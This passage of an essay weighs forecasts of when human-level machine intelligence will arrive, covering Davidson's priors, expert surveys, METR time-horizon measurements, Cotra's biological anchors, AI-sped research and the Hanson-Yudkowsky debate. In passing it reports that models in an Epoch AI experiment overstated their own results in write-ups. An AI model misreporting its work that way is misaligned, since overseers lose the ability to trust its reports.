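Davidson keeps the idea of repeated trials but replaces Laplace's 50% with a lower chance of success in the first year, based on other technologies. He considers cases such as ambitious goals that an established scientific field was explicitly pursuing, and technologies that transformed work and society. He favours a figure between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central value. A reply in the online discussion *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* supports a low figure. Even in a list of unusually quick and dramatic advances, milestones took more than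 fifty years on average to reach, and the list omitted the many projects that failed.

If the first-year chance is 1/N, and one learns from failures at the rate Davidson prefers, the chance after n failures falls to 1/(N + n). The chance of success within m more years is

m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case in which N is 2. The table applies the formula to the date of Bostrom's book.

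| Chance of success in the first year | Chance within ten years, as of 1956 | Chance by 2050, as of 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 38% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 19% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 9% |
| 1/1,000 | 1% | 3% |

The starting assumption changes the answer more than tenfold, and the choice of comparable technologies is a matter of judgement, which Davidson calls highly subjective.

The long wait for machine intelligence lowers its chance of arriving soon much less than sceptics suppose. If the chance of success in the first year of research was 1 in 300, 58 years of failure reduce the yearly chance only to 1 in 358, because someone who expected a hard problem should not be surprised that it took more than 58 years. Davidson concluded that anyone who gives machine intelligence less than about a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 must have believed before the research started that it would probably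 take hundreds or thousands of years, or must have evidence besides the failures.

He also counted trials by research effort and by the computing power used to train the largest systems, both of which have grown quickly. His central estimates for 2036 were 4% counting by years, 8% by research effort and 15% by computing power. After combining these methods and allowing for the chance that the goal is impossible, he gave 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) puts the figure for 2050 at about 11%. Davidson was forecasting programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money, which is a higher standard than Bostrom's.

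Davidson deliberately made these estimates without considering how close existing machines are to the goal. In 2021 he thought this made the near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were still far from it. Today the omission probably makes them too low, because machines can now help to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The estimates are best used as a starting point for someone who has not yet looked at the technology. Even then, a 20% chance this century is far too high to ignore.

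### What experts expect

The table in Bostrom's book came from the survey he conducted with Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people and received 170 replies. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of human-level machines by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, assuming that science continued without major disruption.

The sample was far from representative. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. Only 29 came from the hundred most cited AI authors, and the median year those 29 gave for a 50% chance of human-level machines was 2050. Some respondents may not have answered carefully. Almost 18% ticked a box saying that no method would ever contribute to human-level machines, but only 4% said the probability would never reach 50%.

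Bostrom acknowledged these problems. He thought the respondents gave too little probability to late dates, and he drew only a "weak conclusion" that human-level machines had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century. But he expected faster progress beyond human level than they did. They gave a median probability of 10% that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching human level, and 75% within thirty. The survey therefore gives little support to his case for a fast transition.

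AI Impacts later ran much larger surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report 738 replies in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a much harder test than Bostrom's. The combined forecast for a 50% chance was 2061 in a similar survey in 2016, 2060 in 2022, and 2047 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

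The wording of the question can matter more than that 13-year change. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two answers should be close, but in the 2023 survey the date for occupations was 2116, 69 years after the date for tasks. Respondents who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put the 50% point for all tasks 34 years ahead, while those who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years ahead.

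The table compares the main surveys. It lists how many people replied to each survey, but fewer answered some of the questions.

| Survey | Replies | What machines must do | Year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2164 |
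| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2116 |

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a regular panel of AI experts since 2025, along with superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting other events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from at least 264 experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026. The survey asked about a machine that can outperform nine out of ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a machine exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

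The median date of 2050 assumes that the machine arrives this century. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so their answers imply roughly a 40% chance of arrival by 2050, and a 50% chance only by the late 2050s.

The experts also rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040. On average, they gave a 24% chance that it would be comparable to the effect of agriculture and an 11% chance that it would be larger, comparable to the rise of humans. Together, that is a 35% chance of something on the scale of a machine intelligence revolution within 14 years. Yet their other answers imply only about a 20% chance of a human-level machine by 2039. The first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, which may explain part of the gap. Some experts may also think that less capable machines could change society that much.

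Published reports can misstate what a survey measured. In 2025, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of very rapid progress by 2030. It had asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that such progress had happened. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would think it had no chance of being the most popular answer. The institute corrected the wording after critics objected (*Introducing LEAP*, 2025).

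*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of another bias. Researchers who are optimistic about the field may be overrepresented, because people who think AI will fail are less likely to make a career of it. A larger sample would not remove this bias or the effects of wording.

### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can yet check the forecasts for 2050, but many shorter-term ones have resolved. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey in which 421 people, most of them early in their careers, predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030, so the group was unusually optimistic about AI.

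| What they forecast for 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research problems (human expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| Extremely hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Professional cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Real software faults | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
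| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |

Even these optimists underestimated progress in two of the five technical tests and overestimated it in one. They were furthest off on revenue and public concern, which depend on how people respond to AI as well as on what it can do. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so a year of results gave little reason to trust one group's long-range forecasts over the other's.

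The expert panel's forecast for 2026 was too slow. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos, so about five sixths of the expected gain had come within 18 days.

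Mathematics has also moved faster than some experts expected. In 2025, a quarter of the panel gave only a 30% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 81%. The Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, was proved in 2026. A human mathematician guided the work, so people may disagree about whether AI solved it. One event cannot refute a 30% forecast, but this one is evidence that the more sceptical experts were too cautious. Respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues had placed solving such a problem among the most distant of 39 tasks.

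Forecasters have also been too optimistic. Armstrong and Sotala cite a 2011 prediction that AI would be replacing scientists and other thinking professions within a decade, which it was not doing in 2021. Between 2016 and the surveys of 2022 and 2023, AI researchers moved their forecasts later for 15 of 18 tasks. Then, between 2022 and 2023, they moved them earlier for 21 of 32. Recent forecasts have tended to underestimate what machines can do in tests, but a few years of errors are not enough to calculate how far a forecast for 2050 should move.

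### How much weight opinion can bear

Expert opinion is good evidence against the view that people can safely ignore machine intelligence. If that view were right, nearly all the surveyed groups would be badly wrong in the same direction, including the superforecasters, who have no career in AI to protect. The surveys do not depend on a curve fitted to economic growth, although some respondents may have had such curves in mind.

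Expert predictions are poor evidence for any particular date. Changing the wording of the question can move the answer by decades, and nobody has a record of correctly predicting human-level machines. Agreement between experts is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be, because they read the same papers and use the same systems. Someone who already accepts the arguments about brains or self-improvement would also count those arguments twice by treating the opinions of people persuaded by them as separate evidence.

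AI researchers' forecasts changed sharply between 2022 and 2023, during a year of rapid progress in AI. If that progress caused the change, measurements of what AI systems can do are better evidence than the revised forecasts.

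## What measurements of AI progress add

Forecasting when human-level machines will arrive requires an estimate of the rate of progress, and surveys base theirs only on respondents' judgement. Researchers have also tried to measure progress directly, first in computers and later in AI systems, and to extrapolate the trend.

### Computers and the brain

Bostrom compared computers with the brain in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* The brain has about 10^11 neurons with roughly 5,000 connections each. He assumed each connection carries 100 signals a second and each signal contains about 5 bits, which comes to around 10^17 operations a second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated 10^14 operations a second by working out how much computing the retina's job takes and scaling up to the whole brain.

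The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. If speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power between 2004 and 2008, and the higher estimate between 2015 and 2024. The estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, but this changes the projected date by only 10 to 15 years because a thousandfold increase takes just ten doublings.

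The hardware arrived roughly on time. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 operations a second in 2005, and the American supercomputer Summit passed 10^17 in 2018. Neither was close to a human-level machine, because nobody had the software. Bostrom had expected neural networks to provide it, which now looks right, but he thought that backpropagation, the usual way to train them, worked badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train networks with many billions of connections. Overall, he forecast superhuman AI within the first third of this century, which means by 2033. He also doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about fifteen years.

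Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a much more detailed forecast of this kind in her 2020 report, known as "biological anchors". She asked how much computation it would take to train, rather than just run, a machine that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her comparisons ranged from the computation a human brain does while growing up, about 10^24 operations, to that done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41. Between them were estimates for training a neural network comparable to the brain. She then estimated when this training would become affordable by projecting how fast chips would get cheaper, algorithms would need less computation, and developers would spend more on their largest training runs.

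A simplified version with round numbers shows how the steps combine. Suppose the largest training run in 2020 fell short of the requirement by a factor of a trillion, which is about 40 doublings. If chip prices and the computation needed both halve every two and a half years, and spending doubles every two years, the gap shrinks by 1.3 doublings a year and closes after 31 years, in 2051. Cotra's median was around 2050.

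In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had lowered the bar to machines that could greatly speed up AI research. The rate of algorithmic progress she assumed also looks too slow. She had the computation needed for a given result halving every two or three years, an improvement of about 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year, and every estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list is higher. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the gap in the simplified version closes in 16 years, in 2036. A thousandfold error in the requirement moves the original date by less than eight years. So the forecast was less sensitive to the strange-looking comparisons with biology than to the rate of algorithmic progress.

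### The time horizon

Cotra now works at METR, the organisation whose measurements of software tasks appeared in the expert panel's forecasts. It times skilled people on the tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b determines how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The number h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

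A time horizon of five hours refers to how long tasks take people. The model may finish such tasks much sooner, and it may fail at some of them. If b is 1, a model with this horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people 75 minutes, and reaches 98% only on tasks that take them about six minutes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 228 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The table combines results from the January suite with two later ones.

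| Model | Released | Time horizon (50% success) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
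| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a work week | – |

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information for the GPT-6 Astra figure. It also gives the latest doubling time as about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

A working year is about 2,000 hours, 50 times as long as a 40-hour week. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working year in about 20 months, in the middle of 2028. But METR found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period since 2019, and at that rate reaching a working year would take three years.

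Forecasters who used the slower trend have already underestimated progress. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a time horizon of about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. The slower trend implied somewhat less than 20. In early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), she reported that Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours within weeks and called her forecast much too conservative. By November, GPT-6 Astra had reached a work week, which is at the top of her range.

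### How far to trust it

The measurements are least reliable for the newest models, which matter most to a forecast. Of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. Few tasks were too hard for the best models, so the suite provided little evidence of where their limit was. That is why the range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

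The trend also depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different mix of difficulty, and calls the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

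Most of the tasks have answers that a computer can check, and developers train their models heavily on such tasks. For its November update, METR tested models on some tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models that can complete a week-long programming task may therefore still be poor at deciding what to program.

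In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared estimates of the METR time horizon with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. The estimates were derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. He found that, at an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as the tasks that models complete at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

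If the two kinds of time horizon grew at the same rate, the 33-fold gap between them would be a modest problem. It amounts to five doublings, so models would do at work in 18 months what the benchmark suggests they can do today. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. A few months of data from one company aren't enough to establish the rate, and companies may define tasks or success differently from METR. Still, this is the most damaging criticism of the trend, because a lower growth rate could delay a forecast by many years.

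### Prediction of unseen text

Another measure avoids the problem of choosing tasks. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, a stage called pretraining, and can then test it on text it has never seen. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the piece that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that always assigned the correct piece a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

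In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, tested on its own private code. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped that developers could use the measure for shared safety standards (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). For METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, it falls more in six months than it did in the three years before February 2026.

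Machines that help with research could cause such a change, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, proposes another explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that came out around the time of the break as two years of research arriving together. The company also had spare computing power to use once its methods worked. On this account, people did most of the research at an ordinary pace and the results came late. Such a backlog would have only a temporary effect, so the next few models should help show whether gw is right.

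Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in December and pointed out that loss does not depend on this second stage (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that, among models whose weights are public, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as the best models improved overall. So progress might only have halved even if pretraining had not improved.

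The Techkoll news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the capability indices of Epoch AI and METR do not show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. A sevenfold acceleration in loss therefore does not mean that AI capabilities accelerated sevenfold. METR has suggested that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use extra output, but this is only a hypothesis.

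### Machines doing AI research

The most relevant measurement for an intelligence explosion is how much AI already contributes to AI research. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and said it would not be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*), at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI.

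They point out that this would be a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power. If labour counts for a third of research and computing for the rest, as in one of the models of an intelligence explosion, speeding up research 1.7-fold without more computing power takes 1.7³, or nearly five, times as much labour.

METR could publish very little of Anthropic's data, so outsiders have had to test the claim with public data. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that the blogger began in 2024, compares Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's capability scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI agents with that speedup, because they were not good enough yet. Anthropic's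 scores sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, so it may simply have made the same improvement later.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that another story also fits. Anthropic's larger Mythos models may have produced a single jump, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, and dprkay's version keeps some acceleration. Both critics leave room for AI to have helped, but they make it hard to trust the 80% share, which is a guess about causes rather than something METR could measure.

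Experiments on what AI can do without people give less impressive results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Epoch AI reported that, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated what they had done. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. Their results are hard to interpret because they already had information about the human method.

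In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from work that human researchers had not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A related article, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argues that most tests of automated research are misleading because they use narrow tasks where success is easy to check.

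These results don't contradict a large speed-up at Anthropic. Machines that write code and run experiments quickly can greatly speed up a company's research even if its researchers still choose the questions. But a runaway explosion requires machines to choose the questions too, and the two studies suggest that the models they tested could not. Both studies are small, and developers have released better models since. Epoch AI's newer results also show that such a test soon becomes unreliable, because once people publish a discovery, the next model may learn it in training.

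### A forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project drew a much bolder conclusion from METR's estimate. Several of its members wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research and leads to superintelligence. On 10 November 2026, all the contributors to the project's latest update forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

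That is far from the expert panel's view earlier in the year. The panel's answers implied about a 20% chance that a machine meeting a lower standard would exist by 2039. The AI Futures Project had also been more cautious in August, when its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

The forecast combines several calculations.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
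|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
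| The group's own model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them use the same recent data and several come from one company. An error in METR's estimate or in employees' reports would affect more than one row.

The February 2027 date has a further weakness. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The group then kept only the simulated futures with that speed-up. This is reasonable if the model is sound and progress has followed one of its faster paths. But the surprise could also mean that the model is wrong, and then the remaining futures are wrong too. The group looked for its mistakes and reached no strong conclusion. When it also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the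 date moved later.

The measurement could also be wrong. Suppose someone gives a large speed-up a 4% chance beforehand, and thinks METR's method would report one 80% of the time if it were real and 15% of the time if it were not. After the report, the chance that it is real is only 18%. Forecasters who already distrusted the model would have started above 4%, so they should end up above 18%. The last row of the table leaves out this uncertainty because it treats 1.7 as a fact.

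The group's record doesn't support dismissing it, though. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that, on the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. By July, with more data, the figure was nearer 75%. The predictions were too optimistic, but someone who expected little change would have been much further off.

Its dates have also moved for reasons other than new measurements. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he lowered the time horizon he thought was needed from three years to one, based on how impressive he found Opus 4.6. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

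### Whether this is still curve-fitting

All these forecasts come from fitting curves to data. They can still support Bostrom's argument if, as seems likely, he was setting aside only curves fitted to economic output.

They are better evidence than the growth charts in some ways and no better in others.

| | Curves fitted to world output | Curves fitted to AI data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of data points | 54 in Hanson's series | 11 leading models in METR's January trend; 13 models in OpenAI's loss data |
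| Quality of the data | Mostly guesses before modern times | Repeatable tests, but many estimated times for the longest tasks |
| Closeness to the cause | No information about machines | Direct tests of machines, mostly on checkable tasks |
| Time until a forecast can fail | Usually decades | Months to a few years |

The AI series are short. OpenAI's data has 13 points, and two straight lines that meet at a break have four adjustable numbers. A sevenfold change in slope is unlikely to be noise, but there are too few points since the break to show how long the new slope will last. Epoch AI dealt with a similar problem by judging candidate curves on how well they predicted data left out of the fit. It found that progress sped up on three of its four capability measures around when reasoning models appeared. A single straight line was the best fit for the fourth, which uses unusual machine-learning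 problems and gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Extrapolations therefore still depend on which measure is used.

The largest advantage of measuring AI progress is that it is closer to the proposed cause of the revolution than economic growth data is. Roodman's series of world output would look the same if machine intelligence were impossible, since nothing in it up to 2019 depends on whether a machine could do a scientist's job. METR's results do bear on that question, because models getting stuck at one-hour tasks would be evidence against human-level machines arriving soon, and models finishing week-long tasks would be evidence for it.

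How quickly a forecast can fail matters nearly as much. Von Foerster's curve still looked good almost twenty years after the population growth rate had peaked. Cotra's January forecast looked wrong in March. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the AI Futures Project will find it hard to claim that its forecast was nearly right.

But quick tests check only part of each forecast. They show whether a score has kept rising, but a forecast of human-level machines also depends on what score would be enough. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says it is unclear what time horizon would correspond to automated coding, or whether any finite one would. It also notes that people disagree strongly about whether the time horizon should grow faster than exponentially, and that the answer can greatly change the forecast date. Past scores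 cannot supply the missing threshold. Bostrom had the same difficulty in 1998, when he could predict the hardware fairly well but did not know how much else a mind would need.

### From test scores to effects in the world

A higher score also does not correspond to any fixed amount of useful work. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 40 hours, and that someone has to do the task from scratch whenever it fails. If checking the model's work takes a few minutes, using it saves nearly half of the person's time. If checking takes 10 hours, the average task still needs 30 hours of human work, which saves a quarter of the time, and if checking takes 20 hours, using the model saves no time.

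AI with a given benchmark score could transform software long before it had much effect on hospitals or schools. Programmers can often run tests to see whether code works, whereas mistakes in a hospital or school take longer to notice and do more harm. An average score across tasks also doesn't show which tasks AI still can't do, and those may be the bottlenecks.

Revenue comes closer to measuring effects, since customers usually stop paying for tools that don't help them. The AI Futures Project added it as a forecasting method in August, alongside how much AI speeds up programmers. But revenue depends on prices and competition as well as ability, and a customer may pay for something that helps a worker without replacing any part of the job. Companies' records of which tasks they hand to machines, and how often people have to redo them, would be more informative, but most of those records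 are private.

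## How much the case depends on growth history

Without estimates of past world output, the case for a machine intelligence revolution would lose two of its arguments and some of the numbers in a third. It would keep the evidence that doesn't rely on those estimates, such as the fact that brains are physical systems and METR's timing of programmers. How much the loss would matter depends on the claim someone wants to support.

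### What each argument supports

The table gives a rough judgement of how far each argument supports five claims. "Near" means within a few decades. "Fast" means machines go from human level to superintelligence within years or less, and "large" means explosive economic growth. A dash means the argument does not support the claim by itself.

| Argument | Possible | Likely enough to act on | Near | Fast | Large |
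|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive growth modes | – | Weak | Weak | Weak | Some |
| Single accelerating curve | – | Weak | Weak | – | Some |
| Growth theory | – | – | – | – | Strong, if machines can do nearly every task |
| Brains and evolution | Strong | Some | – | – | – |
| Machines improving machines | Some | Some | Weak | Some | Weak |
| Expert forecasts | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak |
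| Measurements of AI systems | Strong | Strong | Some | Weak | Weak |

Under **Possible**, growth theory gets a dash because it takes the machines' abilities as given. Self-improvement gets "some" because speed and copying could make a human-level machine far more capable than people, but they don't help anyone build the first one. Experts' belief that such machines are possible adds little because it rests mostly on the other arguments.

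Expert forecasts give good support to the claim that a machine intelligence revolution is likely enough to act on, because that claim requires only that the chance is not tiny. The argument from brains and evolution gives weaker support, because Chalmers allows centuries for machine intelligence to arrive and sets aside wars and bans that might prevent it. The growth arguments give some reason to expect change, but they connect that change only loosely to machines.

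In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson forecast a new growth mode within about seven more doublings of output, or seventy years. Industry had produced a little over nine doublings, and the longest earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, had lasted sixteen. The deadline therefore assumes that no mode can outlast the longest one so far. Experts' dates can also shift quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes scepticism in 2025 about early dates, and then, in early 2026, many experts suddenly predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. The growth record of past centuries had not changed in between, so those experts must have been responding to something else.

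Hanson's series suggests a **fast** transition, lasting a few years, but that is how long the economy would take to change. One machine could improve much faster or slower. Self-improvement is rated only "some" because estimates of the returns to research fall on both sides of the threshold for an explosion.

A revolution could be large without being fast in this sense. Hanson reviewed Bostrom's book in 2014 on his own blog, Overcoming Bias. He accepted that machines would eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people and might greatly speed up growth, but he could not see how one small project could out-innovate the rest of the world within weeks. He compared the idea to a person in the year 1000 hearing that industry was coming and imagining that a single blacksmith would forge it.

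The case depends heavily on growth history, which shows that the growth rate can rise a great deal. The argument from self-improvement is rated only "weak" because better AI software could leave the economy's other bottlenecks in place.

Without the first two rows, the case for "possible" would not change, and the cases for "likely", "near" and "fast" would lose only weak support. The claim that the revolution would be large would lose the most support. Growth theory would still support it, but only when combined with separate evidence about what machines will be able to do.

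### Hanson and Yudkowsky on method

These ratings would be too low if patterns in past growth were a better guide to new events than reasoning about their causes. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in blog posts in late 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI becoming enormously more capable in a very short time by improving itself.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and was already worth thinking about. Hanson also listed as common ground that long-term trends are only a weak guide to the future. They disagreed most about whether a single AI program might suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

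An outside view predicts an event from how similar cases turned out, and an inside view predicts it from a causal account of the event itself. Experiments favour the outside view for everyday plans. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past.

Hanson treated animal brains, humans, farming and industry as earlier cases of the same kind of event, a sudden increase in the growth rate. He knew that machine minds would differ from all of them in detail. But people understand every new thing through concepts that leave details out, and which details matter depends on the question. For questions about how innovations spread and speed up growth, he preferred concepts from economics, because thousands of researchers had tried them on other cases over decades.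 Yudkowsky had worked out many of his concepts himself, and they had no such record, which matters because it is easy to make a new theory fit facts one already knows.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team invented the mouse and built a working hypertext system, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson asked why a small self-improving AI project should do any better. Yudkowsky found the comparison astonishing, because a mouse does not redesign the mind of the person using it.

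Yudkowsky trusted the outside view when a new case came from the same source as many old ones, like a student's next essay. He trusted detailed calculation when people understood all the parts, as with the path of a moon rocket. When the underlying causes were new, he thought neither method worked and the best option was a "weak inside view", which means following the causes and drawing only rough conclusions, and only where the arguments point heavily one way.

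He used Moore's law as an example. All the data come from a period when human engineers, whose neurons all ran at about the same speed, designed the chips. If minds that thought a million times faster took over the design work, he would expect faster progress whatever the old trend had been, though he would not say how much faster.

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky added that the forecast depends largely on the comparison chosen. Hanson compared self-improving AI to farming and industry and predicted a faster economy. Another participant compared it to failed prophecies of a new world and predicted that nothing would happen. Yudkowsky said he could compare it to the origin of life and predict a complete break with the past. He called this "reference class tennis". Choosing between the comparisons requires a judgement about causes, so this outside view depends on an inside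 view.

Hanson replied that the two views differ only in degree, and that he had never tried to end the discussion with a single projection. In his IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, he had already conceded that his theory was less accurate and testable than those of the physical sciences. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* points out that nobody would use economic history to work out whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would kill everyone on Earth, and asks what rule determines when economic trends apply. In the comments, Hanson made the good point that his critic had offered no other basis for estimating growth rates.

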